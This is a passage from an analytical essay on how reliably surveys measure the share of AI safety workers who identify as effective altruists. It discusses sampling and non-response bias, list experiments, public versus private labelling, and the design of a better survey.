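The results started an argument about who had attended. One critic wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for people who shared the outlook common in EA and at two offices with close ties to it, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that this cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also saw the event as an echo chamber, in which the organisers invited people who already broadly agreed, gave them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and presented the results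 as the views of the field's leaders.

One of the people who ran the survey replied that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk and that the memos could have had some effect, but thought the critic had overstated it. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did poorly. Many attendees had probably already thought about the questions, and many had probably answered the survey before reading much.

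The reply is fairly convincing about the memos, but they would hardly affect answers to a question about EA identity. Reading a memo on authoritarian takeover might persuade someone to move money towards that problem, but it is unlikely to change whether she calls herself an effective altruist. The choice of guests would affect the answers a great deal, and the organiser largely accepted that part of the criticism.

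Another commenter thought the organiser had conceded the wrong thing, because plenty of people outside that cluster also care about existential risk. The commenter listed five other groups: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people around Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter had expected about that many, and said a better test was whether CEA had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus. The commenter guessed that the summit would do neither very well nor terribly by that standard.

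CEA had tried to find guests outside its own network for the first summit. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and the organisers asked about 25 other people to recommend contacts who might be less well known elsewhere in the community, according to *Summit on Existential Security 2023*. If CEA chose its 2026 guests in a similar way, a question about EA would have had the same weakness as Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which also relied on personal recommendations.

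Interviews with leaders have drawn the same objection. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what the field should do. One commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a post about the same interviews, argued that the interviewees were much less independent of Open Philanthropy than the people who wrote a paper under discussion. The commenter judged independence by ideas and culture as well as by whether someone had ever taken the funder's money.

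Several of the interviewees thought the AI safety movement had been too insular. The people running EA's own organisations were also asking for more outsiders in the field, so this criticism isn't good evidence that the interviewees were distancing themselves from EA.

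## Why people may report the label differently in public and in private

A March 2025 Wired profile of Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, touched on its links to EA. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, told the magazine that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't "identify with that terminology" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

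These answers surprised people who knew the company's history. The post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* presented them alongside a long list of ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. Askell was once married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. She and Daniela's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, were among the first 70 people to take the Giving What We Can pledge. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many early employees also came from EA, though the company now has more than 5,000 staff.

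Askell was describing the company, not herself, and her own website displayed her Giving What We Can membership, which suggests she was not trying to hide a connection. Amodei's answer is harder to defend as a whole, but the part about not identifying with the term may well be true. Her critics objected mostly to the other two parts.

An Anthropic employee, commenting under a pseudonym on the EA Forum, said they identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did. The employee thought the quotes were misleading in isolation, but also that it is very hard to look good when a journalist is searching your past statements for hypocrisy. Another commenter thought the two women were just politely declining to talk about EA.

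The Amodeis have described their relationship to EA differently at other times. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile account of the movement, quotes Daniela's 2017 wedding website, which said she and her partner were "both excited about effective altruism". In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario said that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela later described to Time magazine a position close to what other people mean by "EA-adjacent", comparing it to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation.

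The wedding website expresses excitement about EA, which is not the same as calling oneself an effective altruist, so it doesn't show someone accepting the label in private and rejecting it in public. Both the audience and the year also changed, and FTX collapsed in between, so a real change of view would have produced the same record. Fortune (2026) quotes Dario Amodei contrasting the unfiltered way he talks to staff with "the kind of defensive communication that often is necessary in public", though he wasn't talking about EA.

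A few executives' remarks are weak evidence of how many AI safety workers avoid the label. Journalists question these executives because they are powerful, and powerful people have unusually good reasons to be careful about what they say.

### What "EA-adjacent" might be hiding

Matt Reardon, who writes about the EA community, used the Wired quotes as examples of a much wider habit. He argued that people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 began saying "EA-adjacent" afterwards to protect their reputations. In his view, they hadn't changed their minds about the core ideas or about nearly all of the people involved, and they were still working on the same problems. He thought they would be more believable in distancing themselves from EA if they had left AI safety for unrelated work.

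Reardon objected to people giving evasive answers when asked directly about EA, partly because the person asking usually knows enough to see through the evasion. He didn't object to people who just stopped mentioning EA. He suspected that the evasiveness came from bad advice from communications staff and a fear of guilt by association. He also thought some people justified denying the label by privately defining an effective altruist as a reckless utilitarian, which is not what the questioner means.

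His main explanation, however, was trauma. Effective altruists had watched a student philosophy club become a global movement with billions of dollars behind it, and then lost more than half the money in a few days. He thought this made them overestimate how much outsiders cared. He also saw a free-rider problem, since each person who drops the name makes it harder for the others to keep it.

If Reardon is right, most of the change since 2022 is relabelling. This fits Rethink Priorities' late 2023 survey, in which 31% of respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. But Reardon was generalising from people he had observed, and many who replied to him had other reasons for distancing themselves from EA.

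One reader had been telling people about EA since 2012 and let it shape their career choices. They stopped after they raised concerns about a prominent blogger to staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism and others, and found the response very weak. Another reader said the complaint rested on factual errors. The first replied that a sense of betrayal explains why someone drops a label, whether or not the betrayal was real. That seems right, and FTX could have had the same effect on people who believed EA's leaders should have seen the fraud coming.

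The same reader also blamed confusion about what the brand means. They suggested that saying "I'm an EA" to an outsider is like a liberal Episcopalian saying "I'm a Christian" to somebody who has only heard of Mormons. A newcomer who found EA well after FTX collapsed agreed with many of its principles but decided never to use the name in public. They expected listeners to picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech, rather than someone with a particular way of deciding where charitable money should go.

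A third reader thought any team label would make a person sound biased. People discount a declared Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series. An AI policy researcher who wants officials to take her risk estimates seriously could reasonably avoid the EA label for the same reason, as she could have in 2021.

Some people disagree with the movement. One commenter thought this was the most likely explanation for Anthropic's staff, because people in EA's AI safety wing still debate whether anyone should try to build human-level AI, and Anthropic has decided to try. The dispute is real. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, including a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety. But a dispute about Anthropic within AI safety isn't evidence that either side has given up EA's ideas.

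Disagreement has driven away people on the other side too. A campaigner for a pause in AI development came to identify less with EA, partly because she found the community hostile to advocacy and too close to the AI industry. She still endorses EA's principles and says so when asked. Another early supporter, who had joined when the focus was global poverty, left mainly because they felt AI had since taken over. Neither was hiding their relationship to EA.

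Others had never used the label. One person who worked on EA causes in the UK recalled that before 2020, they and many others in that work wouldn't have called themselves effective altruists. Another reader, whom "adjacent" describes quite accurately, had discovered EA because of the FTX scandal. They gave 5% of their income to effective charities but had serious doubts about utilitarianism and had never been to an EA conference.

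People might not give reliable answers if a survey asked them directly why they avoid the name. One reader who sometimes said "EA-adjacent" listed several possible motives: seeing the typical effective altruist as more hardcore, worrying about future jobs, wanting to win over the person they were talking to, and unconsciously tracking status. They admitted that they might be telling themselves the most flattering story.

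Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, instead responded to the dispute by announcing that he still identified as "an effective altruist, not EA adjacent". He saw FTX as a good reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, but he thought it had no bearing on whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good and act on them. His announcement shows that a senior researcher at a large AI company could use the label openly in 2025, though he was writing to other people interested in EA, who were more likely than most to approve.

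### The flattering answer depends on the audience

In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020), Blair, Coppock and Moor argue that people misreport when they think that someone whose opinion matters to them might learn their answer, would prefer a particular answer, and could punish them for giving a different one. The direction of the error therefore depends on who that person is.

Ruth, the invented safety engineer, would be more inclined to call herself an effective altruist if a funder with EA ties might see her answer, and less inclined if a journalist or an official were asking. Her company could influence her either way, depending on whether its managers see EA as a sign of commitment or as a public relations problem. Surveys run by EA groups could therefore overstate how many AI safety workers use the label in private, while public statements could understate it.

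People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), a review of the research, Tourangeau and Yan concluded that people admit to more embarrassing behaviour, such as drug use, when they fill in a form themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) tested whether such answers were also more accurate by asking University of Maryland graduates about matters such as poor grades and comparing their answers with university records. Graduates who answered online reported more unflattering facts and were more accurate than those who spoke to an interviewer by telephone.

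Most surveys of AI safety workers and the EA community use online forms, so there is no interviewer whose presence can influence the answers. Being identifiable is probably a bigger concern. Many respondents to the 2022 EA Survey logged in or left an email address, and Open Philanthropy could tell which of the people it invited in 2020 had replied.

### Measuring a label without asking anyone to admit to it

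A list experiment lets researchers estimate how common something is without learning whether it applies to any particular person. Suppose that they recruit 1,000 AI safety workers and randomly split them into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements:

- I play a musical instrument.
- I have lived in at least three countries.
- I own a car.
- I have a PhD.

One group sees four statements, and a second group sees the same four and a fifth, "I consider myself an effective altruist". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones.

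Say the first group's average is 1.8 and the second group's is 2.1. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have about the same number of musicians, car owners and so on. The extra 0.3 must come mostly from the fifth statement, so about 30% of the second group consider themselves effective altruists. The researchers could then ask the first group directly. If only 20% said yes, roughly 10% of AI safety workers would seem to be concealing the label. If 40% said yes, about 10% would seem to be claiming a label they don't privately accept.

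The method has two main weaknesses. Anyone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that the fifth is true of them, so researchers need harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The results are also unreliable if the fifth statement changes how people count the others. For example, someone who is anxious about it might report a low number.

The bigger problem is the sample size. People's totals vary for reasons unrelated to EA, which makes the estimate noisy. If the totals have a standard deviation of about 1, the true figure behind the 30% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%. The 10-point gap between the list and the direct question would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the researchers would need about 3,400 people,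 roughly ten times as many as answered Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey.

The true gap may also be smaller than 10 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor compared decades of list experiments with direct questions and found that misreporting was usually below 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. Most of those experiments surveyed the general public, but AI safety is a small field in which people often know one another and depend on the same few funders, so the pressure to give a socially acceptable answer could be stronger.

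A cheaper design would vary the privacy of a direct question. Researchers could randomly assign half the sample to answer anonymously and the other half to have their answers published beside their names. If 30% said yes in private and 20% in public, about 600 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some people would refuse to answer in public, and the researchers would have to report them separately, since refusing may itself be a way to avoid the label. This design directly measures the gap between private and public answers, but it can't show whether the anonymous answers are honest.

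### "I'm not a feminist, but"

Feminism, like effective altruism, has ideas that are more popular than its name. In a 2013 YouGov poll for the Huffington Post, 82% of American adults agreed that men and women should be social, political and economic equals, but only 20% called themselves feminists. So at least 62% of adults, or about three-quarters of those who agreed, accepted the idea without taking the name.

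Reputation surely explains some of the difference, as does uncertainty about what the word means. In a 2005 CBS News poll, 24% of American women considered themselves feminists. When the pollsters defined a feminist as someone who believes in the social, political and economic equality of the sexes, the figure rose to 65%. Hearing a definition can't have changed the women's views about equality, so many must have had a narrower or less attractive idea of feminism in mind the first time.

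*Minding the Gap Between Feminist Identity and Attitudes* (Zucker and Bay-Cheng, 2010) found that women who held feminist attitudes but didn't call themselves feminists differed from feminists in both behaviour and ideology. A single question about equality may not capture such differences. Someone who shares some of a group's views but avoids its label therefore doesn't necessarily identify with it in private.

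An AI safety researcher could agree that people should use evidence to do more good, as nearly everyone does, and still reject EA's practice of comparing very different causes or its emphasis on the far future. A survey that measured belief only by agreement with the first idea would wrongly count her as an effective altruist who avoids the label.

The feminist figures can't be used to estimate the gap in AI safety. In the 2018 EA Survey, only about 10% of people who accepted EA's ideas rejected a loose version of the label, but that survey recruited people who already had some contact with EA. The YouGov poll covered the general public and used a belief that nearly everyone holds. "Effective altruist" also suggests a career, a set of donations and a social circle, so giving people a definition might not increase acceptance of the label as much as it does for "feminist".

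### Patterns that would separate the explanations

To tell whether people had changed their views or only the label they use, a survey that tracked the same people's beliefs and labels over time would also need to ask about the label in more than one setting. Each explanation predicts somewhat different answers.

| Explanation | Agreement with EA's ideas | Private label | Public label | Another sign to look for |
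| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting one's reputation | Steady | Steady | Falls | The gap is largest among people who deal with journalists or officials |
| Disillusion with leaders | Steady | Falls | Falls | Trust in EA organisations falls too |
| Confusion about the brand | Steady | Low or falling | Low or falling | More people accept the label after reading a definition |
| Change of view | Falls | Falls | Falls | People also change how they choose jobs or donations |
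| Never an effective altruist | Any level | Always low | Always low | Older answers or profiles show no use of the label |

Only the first row matches Reardon's argument. Someone who dropped the label because she was disillusioned with leaders would also have relabelled herself in the broad sense, since her beliefs stayed the same, but she would no longer consider herself an effective altruist. If most people who dropped the label did so for this reason, promising them anonymity wouldn't lead them to use it again.

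People will often fit more than one row. The pause campaigner kept her principles but came to distrust the community, and she was open about both. A safety researcher might begin by avoiding the label at work, spend less time with people who use it, and find after two years that she no longer identifies with it. If she were surveyed early, her private and public answers would differ. If she were surveyed later, they would match, and she would seem to have become disillusioned or changed her views, even though she first avoided the label to manage her reputation.

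No published survey of AI safety workers seems to have asked them the label question at two levels of privacy, used a list experiment, or checked whether a definition changes the answer. The nearest evidence comes from the wider EA community. After FTX collapsed, 38% of respondents told Rethink Priorities that they had become less likely to associate with EA publicly, but that figure doesn't measure how they describe themselves in private. The AI safety leaders who advised organisations to drop the EA brand weren't describing their own use of it.

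## How far sampling and non-response could move the figures

Even if everyone answers candidly, a survey's figure for AI safety workers can be wrong because of who took it. The table compares the main surveys, with a dash where a figure is missing. The last column shows the direction in which each result would probably be wrong as an estimate for all AI safety workers. For surveys with no question about EA, it shows the probable direction of error if they had included one about the label.

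| Survey and population | Recruitment | Respondents | Response rate | Question about EA | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EA community, 2014 | LessWrong, EA Facebook groups, contacts | 1,146 | — | Could "loosely" be described as an EA | Too high |
| EA community, 2018 | EA organisations and blogs | 2,884 | — | Same as 2014 | Too high |
| Longtermist workers, 2020 | Advisers' recommendations | 217 | 90% | Engagement | Too high |
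| 80,000 Hours users, 2022 | Adverts, emails, EA Forum | — | — | Engagement | Unclear |
| EA community, December 2022 | EA Survey respondents | 1,312 | 80% of those offered the questions in the main survey | Less likely to associate with EA publicly | Too low |
| EA community, December 2023 | Emails to earlier respondents, EA Forum | 398 | At most about 25% of those emailed | Stopped saying "EA" | Too low |
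| EA community, 2024 | Emails, 80,000 Hours, blogs | 2,078 | — | Comfort telling others about involvement | Too high |
| LessWrong users, 2023 | LessWrong, Discord | 558 | — | Member: yes, sorta or no | Unclear |
| LessWrong users, 2024 | Mostly LessWrong | 279 | — | Member: yes, sorta or no | Unclear |
| Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | Blog and its mailing list | 5,975 | — | Identify: yes, sorta or no | Probably too low |
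| AI safety experts, 2023 | Contacts of CEA staff | 19 | 35% | EA's brand and its effect on safety work | Too favourable to EA |
| People working on catastrophic risks, 2023 | Partly through programmes the survey covered | 329 | — | Influences on career | Too high |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | LessWrong and EA Forum posts | About 125 | — | None | Too high |
| MATS alumni, 2024 | Alumni of four cohorts | 72 | 46% | None | Unclear |
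| AI experts, 2025 | Emails, mostly to conference authors | 111 | 10% | None | Too high for its few safety researchers |
| Existential risk leaders, 2026 | Summit attendees | 59 | — | None | Too high |
| AI safety and ethics researchers, 2026 | Conference attendees, professional networks | 93 | — | None | Probably too low |

The direction of each survey's bias is a matter of judgement. The 2026 survey by Bo and colleagues would probably have given too low a figure, because it reached many academics and ethics researchers. But they also recruited through their own professional networks. It's hard to tell how close those networks were to EA, because they didn't collect detailed information on respondents' political or critical orientations.

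### Non-response

The error from non-response depends on how many people didn't answer and how different they were from those who did:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (share among responders − share among non-responders)

Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 AI safety workers to take a survey and 350 respond. Of the respondents, 70% call themselves effective altruists, compared with 30% of the 650 who don't respond. The true share is 44%, so the survey overstates it by 26 points (0.65 × the 40-point gap between the two groups). If the researcher invited ten times as many people and they responded at the same rates as before, the survey would still give 70%, but with a smaller margin of error around the wrong figure.

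A low response rate doesn't skew the figures if the people who don't respond would have given the same answers as those who do. This may be roughly what happened with the questions about FTX that Rethink Priorities asked in December 2022. More engaged people were more likely to answer them, and so were men (82%, compared with 76% of other respondents). But neither engagement nor gender was related to whether people had become less likely to associate with EA publicly, so these two imbalances probably had little effect on the share who said they had (38%).

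Researchers rarely know what non-responders would have said, but they can calculate worst-case bounds on the share of people who identify as effective altruists. The lower bound is the share if none of the non-responders identify, and the upper bound is the share if all of them do. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people who didn't respond.

The next table assumes that 80% of responders identify as effective altruists, and uses response rates from real surveys. One of these is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), for which researchers invited 92 experts and received 51 responses. They chose people partly for their availability and willingness to take part, which probably raised the response rate.

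| Survey with this response rate | Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longtermist workers, 2020 | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| AGI safety and governance experts, 2023 | 55% | 44% | 89% |
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 46% | 37% | 91% |
| AI safety experts known to CEA staff, 2023 | 35% | 28% | 93% |
| AI experts, 2025 | 10% | 8% | 98% |

The range would have been 10 points at the 90% response rate of Open Philanthropy's survey, but about 65 points for Justen and colleagues' survey, which 19 of 54 experts answered. It would have been wider still for some of their questions about EA, which only 13 or 14 people answered. If 11 of 14 had called themselves effective altruists, the share among all 54 could have been anywhere from 20% to 94%.

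Surveys with a public link usually have no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The 2014 survey of effective altruists is a partial exception. Hurford and colleagues recorded 2,408 visitors to the survey page, of whom 1,146 answered the question about the label and 813 said yes. Among all the visitors, the share who would have said yes could be from 34% to 86%, depending on how the rest would have answered. Hurford and colleagues thought that many of the missing visitors may have closed the page because they weren't effective altruists and felt the survey wasn't for them. If so, the published 71% was too high even for the people who had clicked on the link.

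The worst-case lower bound of 28% assumes that all 35 experts who didn't reply to CEA's survey would have rejected the label, which would be very strange given that nearly all of those who replied accepted it. Assuming instead that at least half of the non-responders would have accepted it raises the lower bound to about 60%, but most of the precision then comes from the assumption rather than the survey.

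### Checking who didn't respond

Researchers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine learning researchers with a 21% response rate, compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and found little difference in citation count, seniority, gender and country of origin. This rules out a large bias from those characteristics, but not from unmeasured ones. A similar check on AI safety workers could rule out a large bias from seniority, but it would reveal very little about bias from ties to EA.

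Another approach is to compare the people invited with the people who answered. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) received responses from 76 of 303 experts. People at nonprofits made up 34% of the intended sample and 39.5% of respondents, while AI safety experts made up 35.6% and 38.2%. If half of the AI safety experts and 5% of the others were effective altruists, the extra safety experts would raise the overall share of effective altruists by only about 1 percentage point. The error could be larger if, among the safety experts, those with EA ties were much more likely to respond.

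The most direct check is to go back to non-responders and ask again. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that did this. The researchers worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely, or a confused idea, would refuse to take part. One conference speaker had told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two groups and pressed them by personal email. The three who answered didn't expect human-level AI to arrive especially late, but they were too few to rule out the bias, and they were also the most willing to be persuaded.

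An AI safety worker who is tired of hearing about EA might react to a survey on it much as that speaker did. This kind of non-response is especially harmful to the accuracy of the figures because the reason for refusing is closely related to the answer the person would have given.

### People the invitation never reaches

The bounds above apply only to the people on the invitation list. Researchers who recruit through EA forums also need to account for AI safety workers who don't read those forums.

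In a hypothetical field of 1,100 AI safety workers, 500 read an EA forum or newsletter and 600 don't. Of the readers, 350 (70%) call themselves effective altruists, compared with 90 (15%) of the others, so the true share is 440 out of 1,100, or 40%. A survey posted only there would give 70%, even if every reader responded. The formula for non-response gives the same 30-point error if the share of people reached replaces the response rate. The survey misses 600/1,100 of the field, and multiplying that by the 55-point gap between the two groups gives 30 points.

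Non-response can then make the error worse. If 60% of the readers who identify as effective altruists respond, but only 30% of the other readers do, 210 effective altruists and 45 others answer the survey. The survey result is therefore 82%, about twice the true share.

Worst-case bounds widen quickly once people who don't read EA forums are included. If 90% of the 500 readers respond and 80% of the responders identify as effective altruists, the share among all readers must be between 72% and 82%, or 360 to 410 people. But anywhere from none to all of the 600 non-readers could identify, so the share in the whole field could be anywhere from 33% to 92%. It seems safe to assume that non-readers are no more likely to be effective altruists than readers are. This lowers the upper bound to 82% but leaves the lower bound at 33%, and the lower bound is the one that matters if the worry is that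 EA surveys overstate the label's popularity.

A comparison by Hurford and colleagues gives some evidence of how much recruitment can change a sample. They looked at two groups of self-described effective altruists who used LessWrong. One group had taken the 2013 LessWrong census, and the other had followed a link from LessWrong to the 2014 survey of effective altruists. About 46% of the census group were students, compared with 33% of the other group. Among non-students, the median donation was $50 in the census group and $1,000 in the other. The survey about effective altruism probably attracted people who had donations to report, since LessWrong's users are unlikely to have become that much more generous in less than a year.

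### How many people work in AI safety?

Estimating what share of the field a survey missed requires knowing how big the field is. A count of AI safety organisations in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same researcher's estimate for 2022 was about 400, of whom 300 did technical work. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year on average since 2010. The estimate for non-technical staff rose fivefold in three years, but some of that increase may come from a more complete list rather than from hiring.

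The researcher found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. The list gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, but someone who works there thought 18 was closer. It gave a Cambridge research centre 25, but an employee guessed that only about a quarter of them did work relevant to the risks of highly advanced AI. The list also omitted several Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without using the term.

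The counts differ most on AI companies. The 2025 count has 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Olson (2026) made a rough count for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with 25 in the 2025 count. Some of these jobs may be new, but most of the gap probably comes from which jobs counted as safety work. Replacing the 105 with Olson's 373 would raise the 2025 total to nearly 1,400.

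Using the larger count of company safety staff would also change the estimated share of effective altruists, because company staff would make up 27% of the field instead of 9%. If 20% of company safety staff and 60% of everyone else were effective altruists, the overall share would be 56% with the smaller count and 49% with the larger one. Changing the definition of an AI safety worker can therefore move the result by more than the sampling error in a good survey.

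No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist, but the field has probably kept growing. By one estimate from that spring, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships during the year. Some people do more than one fellowship, and many won't find a job in the field, but even 400 new hires would add more than a third to the 2025 total.

### What growth does to the share

In a field that grows this quickly, the share of effective altruists can fall a long way without anybody giving up the label. Suppose that 60% of the 400 people working in AI safety in 2022 called themselves effective altruists, and that all 400 stayed and none changed their label. If another 700 people then joined and 25% of them used the label, the overall share would fall to about 38%. The 60% and 25% are invented, but the headcounts match the estimates for 2022 and 2025.

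| | Effective altruists | Everyone | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 240 | 400 | 60% |
| 2025, if nobody changes their answer | 415 | 1,100 | 38% |
| 2025, if a quarter of the original 240 drop the label | 355 | 1,100 | 32% |

The composition effect alone lowers the share across the whole field by 22 points. If 60 of the original effective altruists then stop using the label, that share falls by only another 5 or 6 points, but the share among the 400 people who were there in 2022 falls from 60% to 45%. Because the field has grown, someone who looked only at the overall share could wrongly conclude that FTX had made little difference to those 400 people.

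The opposite mistake would be just as easy to make. If no veteran dropped the label but only about 16% of newcomers used it, the overall share would also be 32%. Accurate surveys in 2022 and 2025 would produce the same pair of figures in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers would need to know when each person joined the field and whether they had previously used the label.

### A better survey

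A better survey would start with a list of people rather than an open link. The researchers could ask AI safety organisations and AI companies for staff lists, then add university groups from their websites and independent researchers from published grants. The 2025 count of organisations would be a useful start, but the researchers would need to add the missing Chinese and academic groups. They would need a clear rule for who counts, such as people who spend at least half their working time on reducing severe risks from AI. Some companies would refuse to share names but might agree to forward individual links to a random selection of their safety staff, which would at least let the researchers calculate a response rate.

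The sample could be fairly small. For a very large population, a margin of error of 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level requires 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 384 random responses. AI safety is small enough that each response covers a noticeable part of it, which reduces the number needed:

384 / (1 + 383/1,100) ≈ 285

The uncertainty about the field's size hardly matters here. If it had 2,200 people instead of 1,100, the survey would need about 327 responses.

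Getting those responses is harder. At the governance experts' 55% response rate, the researchers would have to invite about 515 people. At 25%, they would have to invite 1,140, which is more people than work in the whole field.

Researchers would do better to invite fewer people and try much harder to reach each one. If they emailed all 1,100 workers and 35% responded, they would have 385 answers and a margin of error of about 4 points, but the worst-case bounds for non-response would be 65 points apart. If they instead chose 200 people at random and persuaded 180 to respond, the margin would rise to about 7 points, but the bounds would be only 10 points apart. Paying each respondent $200, as Open Philanthropy did, would cost $36,000.

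Many of Open Philanthropy's invitees already had ties to the funder, though, and a better survey shouldn't rely on such ties. A university survey centre with no funding from EA donors would be a more neutral sponsor, and it could promise that no funder or employer would see individual answers. Confidentiality matters even on less personal subjects, as 18 of the 51 governance experts didn't give permission to be named as respondents.

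The invitation should be neutral too. It could describe a survey about careers and views in AI safety without mentioning EA, so that people's opinions of EA don't affect whether they respond. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told the AI researchers it emailed only that the survey was related to AI. Neutral wording doesn't ensure a high response rate, though, and only 6.2% of those who received that invitation ended up in the sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also limited what people could learn about the survey's content in advance, and 15% took part. It cites a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and notes that surveys sent to more people tend to get lower rates. A survey of 200 people could include personal reminders and phone calls that would be impractical for 20,000.

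The questionnaire could be short. It should ask whether respondents call themselves effective altruists before it asks anything else about EA, since people who have just listed the EA conferences they attended may find it hard to say no. A separate question about engagement with EA should cover only the past 12 months. Respondents would then say what year they began working on AI safety and what they would have called themselves in October 2022.

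Surveying the same people every year or two would track later changes without relying on memory, and would make small changes easier to detect. Suppose that between two waves 6% of respondents drop the label and 1% take it up, a net fall of 5 points. With 285 different people in each wave, the margin of error on the change would be about 7 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With the same 285 people in both waves, it would be about 3 points. The researchers would have to keep in touch with people who changed jobs, including those who left AI safety, and add a new random sample of recent arrivals to each wave so that the survey did not gradually become limited to veterans.
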